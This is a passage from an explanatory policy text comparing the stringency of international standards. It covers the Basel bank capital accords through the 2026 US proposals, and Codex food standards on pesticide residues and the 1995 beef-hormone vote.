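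Van Roy (2008), in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behavior in the Early 1990s*, tried to separate regulatory pressure from market pressure, using data on 576 banks in Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States from 1988 to 1995. He tested whether banks with low capital raised their capital ratios faster than well-capitalised ones, and whether a stock market listing or credit rating, which exposes a bank to investors' judgment, made a difference. Weak banks raised their ratios faster only in the United States, and there only if they also faced market pressure. Van Roy concluded that the accord had a rather limited effect outside the United States.

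The American result is much firmer than the others because his sample contains 459 American banks but only nine British and nine French ones, too few to detect a modest effect. A study of 94 British banks that Jackson and colleagues describe did find a modest effect, with banks close to their regulator's limit raising their capital ratios by 0.44 percentage points more per quarter than other banks. A similar study of 154 Swiss banks found a reliable but very small effect. The accord therefore probably raised capital at weak banks in several countries, but its share of the overall increase is unknown.

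The stricter members kept their requirements above the minimum. The 1991 American law reserved its top category for banks with a total ratio of at least 10 percent and added a separate minimum for core capital of 4 percent of unweighted assets. British supervisors set higher requirements bank by bank, and Switzerland used tougher risk weights. Measured against the national averages of 1988, the 8 percent minimum has a position index of (8 − 6.8) ÷ (11.9 − 6.8), or about 0.24. The true position was probably somewhat higher, because the index compares a legal minimum with the capital banks held, and banks usually hold more than the minimum.

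### Riskier loans at the same weight

The accord gave the same 100 percent weight to a loan to a company with excellent credit and a loan to one that might fail within a year, so each $100 loan required $8 of capital. If the safe loan earned the bank $0.80 a year after average losses and the risky one earned $1.20, the returns on capital were 10 percent and 15 percent. A bank under pressure to earn more on its capital had a reason to drop the safe borrower. Jackson and colleagues call this cherry-picking and describe it as the oldest way for banks to exploit the gap between the rules' measure of risk and the actual risk, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage.

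The invented bank from the start of this section shows the effect. Suppose its $400 million of company loans would lose 5 percent, or $20 million, in a bad year. Its capital of $48 million would cover that loss 2.4 times. The bank then raises $6 million of new equity and uses it to repay depositors, which increases its capital ratio from 8 to 9 percent. At the same time, it swaps some of its safer company loans for riskier ones, so its company loans would lose $22 million in a bad year. Its capital of $54 million would cover that loss 2.45 times. The reported ratio has risen by 12.5 percent, but the bank's protection against a bad year has risen by about 2 percent.

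Nobody knows how much of this banks did. They didn't publish the risk of their loans within each class, and the few studies that estimated total risk from share prices did not account for other influences. Van Roy could not have detected it because he measured risk by the ratio of weighted to total assets, which stays the same when a bank replaces one company loan with another. Banks do seem to have responded to the boundaries between classes. Loans to banks outside the rich countries had a weight of 20 percent if they ran for up to a year and 100 percent if they ran longer, and those banks borrowed more at short terms than equally rated banks in rich countries.

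The better evidence concerns securitisation, in which a bank sells loans to a separate company that pays for them by issuing securities to investors. The review gives the example of a bank with $200 of loans and $24 of capital, a capital ratio of 12 percent.

- If the bank sells $40 of loans and keeps none of the risk, its ratio rises to 15.0 percent. The bank really is safer.
- If it sells $42 of loans but lends the buyer $2 and agrees to take the first losses, the ratio rises to 13.9 percent. It still bears most of the risk, because losses on good loans rarely exceed that first $2.
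- If the separate company makes the same $42 of loans itself, again with $2 from the bank, the ratio is 15.0 percent. The bank bears about as much risk as in the previous case but reports the same ratio as a bank that has shed it.

The arbitrage was profitable only if the first-loss loan was small, so banks had most reason to securitise their best loans and keep the weaker ones. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of such securities outstanding, excluding mortgages, equal on average to over 12 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Not all of this was arbitrage, because banks also securitise to find cheaper funding or spread their risks. But Jackson and colleagues concluded that the reported capital ratios of some large banks were becoming less meaningful. The committee replaced the 1988 weights with more detailed ones in its second accord, in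 2004.

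## Bank capital rules after 1988: Basel II, Basel III and national departures

The Basel Committee published its second accord, known as Basel II, in June 2004. The accord tried to stop banks from exploiting the crude 1988 risk weights, and it did this by letting large banks estimate the risk of their own loans. It kept the 8 percent minimum, but a bank's own estimates now helped determine how much capital that minimum required.

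### Risk weights from a bank's own models

Basel II offered two main routes. Under the standardised approach, the weight on a company loan depends on the borrower's credit rating, from 20 percent for the best to 150 percent for the worst. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year (PD). In the advanced version it also estimates the share of the loan it would lose (LGD). A formula that the Committee wrote turns these estimates into the capital K required per dollar lent:

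K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity adjustment

N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R measures how strongly defaults move together. The first term inside the brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand. The formula subtracts PD, the ordinary default rate, because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses from provisions and interest income. The table applies the formula to a $100 loan to a large company that has two and a half years to run and would lose 45 percent of its value in a default.

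| Estimated chance of default in a year | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | $2.37 |
| 0.5% | 70% | $5.57 |
| 1% | 92% | $7.39 |
| 5% | 150% | $11.99 |

The 1988 accord required $8 in every row, which rewarded banks for dropping safe borrowers. The formula removes much of that reward, but it also gives banks a new way to save capital. A bank that estimates the chance of default at 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent needs a quarter less capital. A supervisor will find it hard to prove the lower estimate wrong, because the difference among 1,000 such borrowers is five defaults a year, which could be luck.

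The Committee said it aimed to keep the total amount of capital in the banking system about the same. The American agencies tested the formula in their fourth quantitative impact study, in which 26 banks calculated how much capital they would have to hold. Required capital fell by 15.5 percent in total, and the median bank's fell by 26 percent. Changes at individual banks ranged from a cut of 47 percent to an increase of 56 percent. Requirements for home mortgages fell by about 61 percent, and those for credit cards rose by about 66 percent.

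Part of the fall came from timing, because banks had based their estimates on good years with few defaults. This is also a problem with the method, since the estimates will be lowest when a boom is about to end. The Committee's fifth study, in 2006, found a smaller fall of 6.8 percent for large international banks. Banks using the advanced models needed 7.1 percent less capital, and those on the standardised approach needed 1.7 percent more.

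The variation in the results alarmed the American agencies, which postponed their rule, restricted it to the largest banks and kept a separate minimum based on unweighted assets. They adopted the rule in December 2007, and no American bank finished its trial period with the new models until 2014. European banks moved sooner. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock won approval for its models in the summer of 2007 and raised its dividend by about 30 percent as a result. Depositors queued to withdraw their money that September. The direct cause of the bank's failure was that it could no longer borrow in the markets, but its models had allowed it to plan on paying out capital shortly before it needed more.

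### Did the banks write the rules?

Large banks had long wanted to use their own models. In 1996 the Committee let them do so for trading risk, and the Institute of International Finance, an association of big international banks, then pressed for the same treatment of loans.

Ranjit Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that these banks captured the process, mostly because of timing and access. The institute had close personal ties to the Committee and put its case while the agenda was still open. Smaller banks and developing countries came in after the main choices were settled. The impact studies fit this account, showing the biggest savings for banks able to run advanced models. In October 2003 the Committee also agreed to stop requiring capital against expected losses, as banks had urged.

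Kevin Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used documents and interviews to study the lobbying over Basel II. He agrees that industry groups had extensive access but finds that they often did not get what they asked for. For example, the Committee refused to let banks use full portfolio models of credit risk, which would have let them calculate their own credit for diversification. Over the banks' objections, it also imposed a new capital charge for operational risk, meaning the risk of losses from fraud, lawsuits or failed systems, though it reduced the size of the charge.

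Young and Lall disagree largely because they measure different things. Young compares what lobbyists requested with what they got, and by that measure they often lost. Lall compares the final accord with the Committee's original aims. An industry that gets three of its ten requests has lost most of them, but the rule may still be much weaker than it would have been otherwise. Lall's comparison is more useful for judging whether stringency rose or fell, but it can't show that banks caused the whole change, because governments lobbied too. In 2001 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, rejected the draft because he feared it would make credit more expensive for medium-sized firms, and the Committee lowered the requirement for loans to small companies.

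### Basel III raises the minimum

Many banks that needed rescuing in 2008 had reported capital ratios comfortably above the minimum. The old rules required common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, to be only 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. In 2010 the Committee agreed on Basel III, which raised that minimum and added a buffer above it. A bank whose ratio falls into the buffer can keep operating but must restrict dividends and bonuses.

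| Percent of risk-weighted assets | Basel II | Basel III minimum | Minimum plus buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity | 2.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| All tier 1 capital | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Total capital | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10.5 |

National authorities can require up to 2.5 percentage points more capital in a credit boom. Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, face a further surcharge of at least 1 point. A leverage ratio requires tier 1 capital of 3 percent of total exposures, whatever their risk.

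The new definition of capital mattered as much as the new percentages. Goodwill, for example, no longer counts, because a failing bank can't pay anyone with it. In the Committee's impact study, the common equity of large banks at the end of 2009 averaged 11.1 percent of risk-weighted assets under the old definition and 5.7 percent under the new one. Together, those banks were €577 billion short of the common equity needed to reach 7 percent.

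They then raised a great deal of capital. *Courting Crisis* (Kress 2026), a critique of recent American policy, reports that the common equity ratio of the largest American banks rose from low single digits to roughly 13 percent. Federal Reserve staff put the increase at more than $1 trillion (Aiken, Barger and colleagues 2026, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*). This agreement was deep in the sense of Downs and colleagues, because the shortfall shows how much capital many banks had to add. But the accord was not the only cause of the increase. American stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, also pushed banks to hold more capital, and most governments would have tightened their rules after 2008 anyway.

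Basel III left the internal models in place. In 2013 the Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Their assessments differed so much that a bank with a true capital ratio of 10 percent could have reported anything from 8 to 12 percent, although most banks stayed within one percentage point of the benchmark. In December 2017 the Committee responded with an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standardised approach would give.

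The hypothetical bank used to illustrate the 1988 accord also shows how the floor works. Its risk-weighted assets are $600 million under the standardised approach, so it needs $48 million of capital at 8 percent. If its own models put those assets at $360 million, it would need only $28.8 million without a floor. With the floor, it must count $435 million and hold $34.8 million. However low the models' estimates are, the bank's capital requirement can't fall more than 27.5 percent below the standardised one.

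Members had disagreed widely on the level of the floor. A 2010 statute required the biggest American banks to calculate their capital requirement under both their own models and the standardised approach and meet the higher one, which works like a floor of 100 percent. The EU's old floor, tied to the 1988 rules, was about to expire. French negotiators held out for 70 percent and the Americans for 75. If the weakest member had no floor and the strictest had 100 percent, the agreed 72.5 percent scores 0.725 on the position index. The score is rough, because the American standardised approach differed from the Committee's. The agreement also sets only a minimum, so the United States could keep its tougher test.

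### The Committee reviews its members

In 2012 the Committee began sending teams from other countries to compare each member's rules with the agreed text. The teams grade each member compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

In December 2014 the Basel Committee's assessors judged the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant. Two departures weighed heavily in the EU's grade. EU law cut the capital required for loans to small and medium-sized firms by nearly a quarter, and it exempted banks' derivatives with most ordinary companies from a capital charge for the risk that the other party's credit worsens. The Committee could publish the grade but could not penalize the EU. The EU kept both departures, and in 2019 it extended the capital reduction to larger loans.

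The reviews led some countries, including China and Switzerland, to amend their regulations while the assessors were still at work. Governments seem to have responded to the publicity by fixing easily corrected drafting gaps, and much less by removing concessions that domestic firms valued.

Other members went above the minimum. Singapore requires a common equity ratio of 6.5 percent before any buffer, compared with the Committee's 4.5 percent. The reviewers list such provisions separately and don't let a strict rule in one area make up for a weak one elsewhere. That is sensible for checking a minimum standard, but it means the grades can't be used to rank countries by overall strictness. They also cover only the written rules, not how strictly a country supervises its banks.

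### The United States: from a 19 percent increase to a cut

The United States, the strictest large member on several measures, is now lowering its requirements, and supporters of the change describe the existing rules as "gold plating" of the Basel minimum. But in July 2023, after several regional banks had failed, the American agencies proposed a version of the 2017 Basel package that would have raised requirements. Common equity requirements would have risen by 16 percent for the affected bank holding companies as a group, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and by about 19 percent for the largest.

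Banks fought the proposal hard. Regulators received more than 350 comment letters, and the industry ran a coordinated campaign warning that lending would move out of banks (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revision that would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 9 percent. Regulators did not adopt that plan either. Barr gave up the post in early 2025 but stayed on the Board, and Michelle Bowman replaced him as vice chair.

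The halving from 19 to 9 percent is better evidence of industry influence than anything that came later, because the same official was in charge before and after. The shift from a 9 percent increase to a cut followed a change of administration, so elections may explain it just as well as lobbying does.

On 19 March 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 plan and issued three new proposals.

- The Basel III proposal covers banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). They would calculate their requirement once instead of twice, and could no longer use internal models for credit risk.
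- A second proposal would shrink the American surcharge on G-SIBs.
- A third would lower the risk weights on ordinary lending, such as mortgages and company loans, for most other banks.

Aiken and colleagues estimated how much each change would raise or lower required common equity, and they included the stress test changes that the Federal Reserve had already proposed.

| Change in required common equity | Largest banks | Large regional banks | Banks under $100 billion |
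|---|---|---|---|
| Basel III proposal | +1.4% | | |
| Smaller G-SIB surcharge | −3.8% | | |
| New risk weights for other banks | | −6.1% | −7.8% |
| Counting unrealised gains and losses | | +3.1% | |
| Stress-test changes | −2.4% | −2.2% | |
| Total | −4.8% | −5.2% | −7.8% |

So the part that implements the international agreement raises requirements slightly, but changes to purely American additions more than offset that increase. The regional banks' increase comes from a rule that would make them count paper losses on some of their bonds, the kind of losses that helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

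Dollar estimates vary. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that a Federal Reserve official gave reporters a figure of $20 to $21 billion before the stress-test and leverage changes. Kress writes of nearly $88 billion for the largest banks, but the staff figures don't support that number. The surcharge cut of 3.8 percent is worth $33 billion, so a total cut of 4.8 percent would be about $42 billion. The $88 billion probably covers the whole industry, since he equates it with a fall in the system-wide ratio from 13.4 to 12.9 percent.

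Two further changes are already final. In November 2025 the agencies relaxed the leverage ratio for the largest banks, which lowered tier 1 requirements for the holding companies by less than 2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). On 30 September 2026 the Board voted 6 to 1 to adopt the stress-test reforms, which include averaging results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

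When the comment period closed in June, banks still wanted lower requirements, including less capital for trading, none for unused credit card lines and a smaller surcharge, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Federal Reserve would finish the rules shortly. The Board is due to vote on 10 December 2026, according to Gayed's investor newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026). The final percentages may differ from those of March.

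How far the United States has loosened its capital rules depends on the baseline. The largest banks' requirement falls by about 5 percent relative to the rules in force, and would be roughly a fifth lower than under the 2023 plan. According to Bowman's *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026), it is still higher than in 2019 because rule changes after 2019 and automatic growth in the surcharge had pushed it up.

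### What the two sides dispute

Bowman argues that because the American stress tests and the Basel rules both require banks to hold capital against trading losses and operational risk, raising one requirement and lowering the other should leave the total about right. She also says that costly rules have driven mortgage lending and servicing to firms outside the banking system. Governor Waller (2026) wrote in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* that capital requirements "are not free" and that customers and the wider economy pay for them.

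Barr cast the only vote against the March proposals at the Federal Reserve. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) supports parts of them but counts more than twenty material departures from the Basel text, all of which lower requirements. He estimates that the proposals and the leverage change together cut tier 1 requirements for the G-SIBs by 6 percent, or $60 billion.

His sharpest objection concerns trading, where the proposal would still allow internal models but use the standardised result as a cap, with no output floor. If a bank that only trades has a standardised requirement of $80 million and its models produce a figure of $40 million, the Basel floor would raise its requirement to $58 million, while the American proposal would accept $40 million. If its models produce $100 million, the American proposal would let it hold $80 million. The bank would therefore hold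 the lower of the two amounts, whichever method is right. Federal Reserve staff reply that the American version recognises diversification better and allows models only where the data are good. That may justify using models more widely, but it doesn't explain why a bank should be allowed to ignore a model that shows a higher risk.

The proposal is stricter than Basel on loans. The largest banks could no longer use their models there, so a floor would have little effect. It is still looser than the current American rule, which makes those banks calculate their capital requirement two ways and meet the higher result. Kress regards that double calculation as a safeguard against mistakes and gaming.

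Both sides of the surcharge debate accept that the United States calculates the surcharge by two methods, an international one and a stricter one of its own. They also accept that the American method uses fixed coefficients, so the surcharge rises even when a bank grows only as fast as the economy. Bowman has good reason to want to index it, because the Board promised in 2015 to review the coefficients and never finished a review.

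Bowman's argument is weaker on short-term wholesale funding, which is borrowing from other financial firms that can be withdrawn overnight. If this funding makes a bank fragile, the score should rise as the bank uses more of it. The Board meant it to account for 20 percent of the score, but it turned out to account for about 30 percent. Bowman treats the excess as an error to correct. Barr replies that banks rely on this funding more than the Board had assumed, so the danger is greater. He notes that it grew from about 30 to 40 percent of risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024.

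The evidence on how capital requirements affect lending is thinner than either side suggests. Kress points out that banks' share of credit to households and companies rose between 2011 and 2016, as the first Basel III increases took effect, and that American banks have earned higher returns than European ones despite holding more capital. Both facts weaken the claim that high requirements cripple banks. But the economy was recovering in those years, and total credit can hold steady while mortgages move to other lenders, so neither fact refutes Bowman's narrower claim about mortgages. Some of the freed capital may go to shareholders, since the largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026.

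The two camps also disagree about who should judge how much capital is enough. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks investors price bank risk faster and better than regulators can. But investors who expect a government rescue have less reason to price that risk, and the same markets funded the banks that failed in 2008. In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Barr says American requirements are already near the bottom of the range that academic researchers consider best.

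### Europe waits for Washington

Barr fears that a weak American version could set off a race to the bottom. The EU and Britain had already been holding back while they waited to see what the United States would do.

The EU began applying most of the 2017 package in January 2025. The output floor reaches 72.5 percent only in 2030, and loans to companies without a credit rating get softer treatment until the end of 2032. The European Commission postponed the new trading rules by one year and then, in June 2025, postponed them again until January 2027. Its reason was that European banks compete with American ones in trading and would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to meet the new standard.

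In January 2025 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, postponed the start of its entire package from 2026 to 2027 to wait for clarity about American plans. That July it proposed delaying the trading models by another year.

These delays fit fairly well with Miles Kahler's caution that in finance the biggest market may prefer lenient rules and export them. No American official had to ask European regulators to put off rules they had helped to write. They did so because their banks' main competitors might not face the same rules, and an international minimum gave them no protection against a large member that went below it or was slow to adopt it. Still, the delays fall well short of a race to the bottom. Britain's regulator expected its final package to raise large banks' tier 1 requirements by less than 1 percent, and Bowman compares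 the American Basel III proposal to it because both are small increases. The American cut comes from the surcharge and the stress tests, which other countries never had in the same form. Foreign regulators could most easily follow the United States downward on trading, where they also have the strongest competitive reason to do so.

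## Codex food standards: pesticide residues and growth hormones

International food standards work almost the opposite way from Basel III, which sets a minimum that members may exceed as far as they like. If a government allows less pesticide on apples than the international limit, countries that sell it apples can demand a scientific justification. Other countries have little ground for complaint if it allows more.

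The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) sets the limits. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the WHO, founded it in 1962 to protect consumers and help the food trade. It also writes standards on hygiene, additives and labelling. In July 2026, for example, it approved guidelines on Salmonella and Campylobacter in chicken meat (Whitworth 2026, *Codex adopts standards on chicken meat and allergen labeling*). Hygiene guidance is hard to rank by strictness, but residue limits are numbers, and researchers have compared thousands of them.

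### How Codex sets a limit

One of the two numbers regulators use for each pesticide is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. Scientists find the highest dose that had no visible effect on test animals and divide it by a safety factor, often 100. If that dose is 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, dividing by 100 gives an acceptable daily intake of 0.02 milligrams per kilogram, or 1.2 milligrams for a person who weighs 60 kilograms.

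The maximum residue limit is the most pesticide that may remain in a particular food. It is based on field trials in which researchers spray a crop as heavily as the farming rules allow and measure what is left at harvest. The limit therefore depends mainly on how much farmers are allowed to spray, although Codex sets one only after its experts have agreed on an acceptable intake.

GAO's *International Food Safety* (1991), a study that the US Congress's audit office made for the Senate agriculture committee, describes the procedure.

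1. The Codex Committee on Pesticide Residues, which consists of government delegations, chooses a pesticide.
2. The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, a panel of scientists whom FAO and WHO appoint as individuals, reviews the evidence and recommends an acceptable intake and residue limits.
3. Governments and international organisations comment.
4. The committee debates the draft and either forwards it or returns it to the scientists.
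5. The full Commission considers the draft.
6. Governments comment again.
7. The committee debates the draft again. For uncontroversial limits the Commission can skip this step and the one before it.
8. The Commission adopts the limit.

Veterinary drugs go through the same steps with a different committee and a different panel, the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives. The Commission seeks consensus, but if it can't reach one, it can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast.

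The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a manufacturer to do a study, but the scientists who advise Codex can't, so they work with the data they receive. The EPA's pesticide office had 724 staff and a budget of about $77 million in 1990, while all of Codex ran on $3.7 million in 1989.

### Industry in the delegations

Companies take part in Codex through their international associations, which attend as observers, and through seats in national delegations. Rosman (1993) reports in *Public Participation in International Pesticide Regulation* that of the 197 participants at the pesticide committee's April 1991 meeting, 124 represented governments, 50 came from agrichemical companies, 14 came from food companies, two represented consumers, and seven named no affiliation.

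The US delegation to a recent committee meeting included observers from the pesticide makers' association, the citrus growers of California and Florida, and Hershey Foods. An official told Rosman that the delegation made its own decisions but took "important input" from them. Consumer advocates first joined the US advisers to Codex in 1991, when four of them served alongside thirty people from companies and trade groups. American food companies had paid for the country's early participation because the State Department refused to.

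Rosman concludes that limits written with so many industry representatives present will favour trade over health. But the seat count measures access rather than influence, and he concedes that Codex limits were neither consistently higher nor consistently lower than American ones. Industry representatives also don't all want the same thing, since a pesticide maker gains from a high limit, while an exporter mostly wants the same limit everywhere.

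### Legal weight from the World Trade Organization

Until 1995, governments could ignore Codex without penalty, and most never told it whether they accepted its pesticide limits. In January 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work, and its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, took effect. The agreement makes Codex the reference for food safety, and members' obligations depend on how their rules compare with Codex standards.

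- A member whose rule conforms to the Codex standard enjoys a presumption that the rule is legal.
- A member may choose a higher level of protection, but its rule must then rest on an assessment of the risk.
- If the evidence is too thin for an assessment, a member may restrict a food provisionally while it looks for more.

Codex limits remained voluntary, as a British minister told Parliament in October 1995 (Hansard 1995). But a country that adopts them is safe from most complaints, while a country with stricter limits may have to defend them before a WTO panel. The WTO agreement therefore neither sets a minimum standard nor requires all countries to adopt the same one.

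Rosman, writing while the text was still a draft, warned that if an exporter challenged an American limit, officials might raise it to the Codex figure to end the dispute, and that the American public would have had little say in that figure. Whether this would make food less safe depended on how the Codex and American limits compared.

### What GAO found in 1991

GAO tried to match every Codex pesticide limit to its U.S. counterpart. Codex sets some limits for whole groups of foods, and splitting these into single foods gave GAO 3,336 combinations of a pesticide and a food. It could compare only 1,267 of them (38 percent). The United States had no limit for 31 percent, and the two systems defined the residue or the food differently for another 31 percent.

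GAO also compared the acceptable daily intakes of 78 pesticides. In the table, a lower number is stricter. GAO's figures for the equal cases are partly calculated by subtraction.

| What GAO compared | Number | US lower | Equal | Codex lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comparable residue limits | 1,267 | 19% | 47% | 34% |
| Residue limits on 20 major traded crops | 353 | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Residue limits for probable carcinogens | 139 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
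| Acceptable daily intakes | 78 | 66% | 18% | 16% |

Large gaps between residue limits were rare. In about 8 percent of cases, one limit was more than ten times the other, and each system had the higher limit in half of those cases. Acceptable intakes differed more, and for 18 percent of the pesticides the American figure was at least ten times lower.

The comparison leaves out the cases where American law was strictest. If the United States has set no limit for a pesticide, imported food with any residue of it is illegal. In 1990 American officials seized European wine that contained procymidone, a fungicide common in European vineyards, because the United States had never set a limit for it. The trade stood to lose up to $300 million. The manufacturer applied for a limit and suggested the draft Codex level, and in April 1991 the EPA issued a temporary limit after finding no significant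 risk.

About 1,000 Codex limits had no American counterpart. Counting them as cases where the United States was stricter reverses the result, with the United States stricter on about 1,240 limits and Codex on about 430. But that count overstates American caution, because in many of these cases nobody had used the pesticide in the United States or asked for a limit.

### Why one system can be both stricter and looser

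The United States tended to have lower acceptable intakes and higher residue limits than Codex because the two numbers are set on different grounds. The acceptable intake depends on how cautiously scientists interpret animal tests. American and Codex scientists could agree on the highest harmless dose and still choose safety factors of 1,000 and 100, respectively, which would make the American acceptable intake ten times lower.

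Pesticide residue limits depend partly on how farmers use the pesticide. According to GAO, Californian farmers could apply the insecticide permethrin to lettuce six to eight times a season, while farmers in parts of Europe could reportedly do so once or twice. Some countries let farmers harvest three days after spraying, while others made them wait 21 days for the same pesticide. A country with more pests and a shorter wait needs a higher limit, regardless of how cautious its toxicologists are.

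Minor differences in method also affect the limits. The Codex scientists rounded limits up to steps such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 parts per million, whereas the EPA preferred more exact figures but more often kept unusually high trial results in its calculations. If the highest residue in the trials was 0.3 parts per million, Codex would set a limit of 0.5 and the EPA might set 0.3, even though farmers used the pesticide in the same way.

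American residue limits tended to be higher than Codex limits, with probable carcinogens as the main exception. The Codex scientists assumed that most carcinogens, like other poisons, have a harmless dose, and they based the acceptable intake on it, sometimes with a larger safety factor. The EPA assumed that any dose carries some risk and asked whether that risk was small enough, often using one in a million as the benchmark. This difference helps explain why the American limit was lower in 55 percent of the cases for probable carcinogens, though the group contained only 16 pesticides.

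American officials who read a draft of the GAO report worried that readers would conclude that one system protected people better. Their concern was reasonable, because a lower residue limit may only mean that farmers spray less. A regulator has to add up the residues in everything people eat to find out whether a lower limit matters for health.

### Diquat and malathion

GAO did this sum for three pesticides. It multiplied each food's residue limit by the amount of that food an average American ate, added the results, and compared the total with the acceptable daily intake:

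possible intake = (limit for food 1 × amount eaten) + (limit for food 2 × amount eaten) + …

Under American residue limits, the possible intake of the weedkiller diquat was 0.00069 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, or 31 percent of the American acceptable intake of 0.0022. Under Codex limits, it would have been 0.00208, or 94 percent of the acceptable intake.

Codex, however, had its own acceptable intake for diquat, 0.0080 milligrams, and the intake under Codex residue limits was only 26 percent of that. The same diet was therefore either close to the limit or far below it, depending on which acceptable intake was right. Adopting only the Codex residue limits would have used up most of the United States' safety margin, but the change would have appeared harmless if the government had also adopted the Codex acceptable intake.

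For the insecticide malathion, by contrast, the possible intake was lower under Codex limits, at 268 percent of the acceptable amount, than under American limits, at 493 percent. Both figures overstate actual intake because they assume that every serving carries the maximum residue. This almost never happens, since farmers don't treat every field and residues decline in storage and cooking. Many of the American malathion limits were also decades old, set when the government required less data. For the third pesticide, triforine, the difference was small, with 14 percent under American limits and 11 percent under Codex limits.

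GAO picked these three because their limits differed a lot, so they show what harmonization could do at the extremes, not on average. Rosman cites American inspections in 1987 that found fewer than 1 percent of 14,492 food samples broke the legal limits. If most food is well below the limit, a moderate change in the limit alters the residues people eat only if farmers respond by spraying more.

### Later comparisons

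Both sides have since revised many limits. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 made the EPA reassess all its existing limits within ten years, with extra protection for children. If the EPA proposes a limit that differs from the Codex one, it must now publish its reasons, but it does not have to adopt the Codex limit. GAO closed its recommendation after the EPA began considering Codex standards and checking whether differences could affect health or trade.

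The European Union replaced its members' separate pesticide limits with common ones in 2008. Where no specific limit exists, a default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram applies, which is about as low as laboratories can routinely measure. Many European limits are low because the default applies, not because scientists found the pesticide dangerous.

FAO's *Understanding international harmonization of pesticide maximum residue limits with Codex standards* (2020) compares limits for rice in 19 large producing and trading economies. Codex had 82 limits for rice, most of which governments had not adopted. Most of the developing countries in the sample relied heavily on Codex. In the other economies, usually fewer than 25 percent of the limits matched Codex. In a 2017 FAO comparison, five major economies tended to set stricter limits than Codex, especially for cereals, herbs and spices.

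That looks like a reversal of 1991, when Codex was more often stricter, but the two comparisons cover different countries and foods, and default limits count as strict. FAO gives much the same reasons for the differences as GAO did three decades earlier: different residue definitions, farming practices and readings of the toxicity studies. Countries that have worked with Codex for sixty years still haven't settled these points.

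FAO also studied trade and found that countries with stricter limits than Codex imported more rice. These countries tend to have safety-conscious consumers who eat a lot of rice, so the strict limits probably did not cause the higher imports. Exporters may face extra costs when the importing country's limits are stricter than their own country's.

In poor countries that lack the staff to evaluate hundreds of pesticides, adopting a Codex limit often raises stringency because there was no limit before. Rich countries mostly keep their own limits. In July 2026, FAO was still asking governments to strengthen their implementation of Codex standards.

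### The 1995 vote on beef hormones

Ranchers in the United States, Canada and several other countries implant hormones in cattle to make them grow faster on less feed. The European Community banned the practice in 1988 and then banned imports of meat from treated animals. The import ban may have cost American producers over $100 million in lost sales in 1989, according to an estimate that GAO cites.

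The Codex scientists had evaluated five hormones. They considered a numerical limit unnecessary for three natural ones, including oestradiol, because treated meat adds little to what the human body makes. For the two synthetic hormones, trenbolone acetate and zeranol, they proposed limits of 2 micrograms per kilogram in muscle and 10 in liver. In 1991, Codex declined to adopt such limits. When it reconsidered the question in July 1995, the WTO agreement had been in force for six months, and a Codex limit would help the United States challenge the European ban.

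The Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of that session records a long debate over whether to base the decision on existing science alone or also consider other factors. Spain, speaking for the EU, asked to postpone the decision until after a scientific conference that the European Commission was organising. Countries voted on the postponement by roll call.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
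|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the decision on hormones (roll call) | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| Adopt the hormone limits (secret ballot) | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| Postpone the decision on bovine somatotropin (roll call) | 33 | 31 | 6 |

Fourteen of the EU's fifteen members voted to postpone (Luxembourg is missing from the list), along with Norway, Switzerland, Poland, Russia, Turkey and India. The United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Brazil, Japan and China voted against, as did many countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia. The United States then asked for a secret ballot on the limits themselves, so nobody knows for certain how each country voted on them. Because the totals were close to those of the roll call, most countries probably stayed on the same side.

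The European Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted Codex's promises of transparency, and said the Community might rethink its participation. Several of its members dissociated themselves from that threat, and Britain from the whole statement. The Community stayed and became a full member of Codex in 2003.

The same meeting postponed limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. This time Britain voted with the Americans, but South Korea, Hungary, Iran and Lebanon moved to the European side. Codex considered the question for another twenty years and in 2015 again declined to adopt a standard, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). A shift of a few votes, among similar delegations hearing similar arguments, decided whether an international limit existed.

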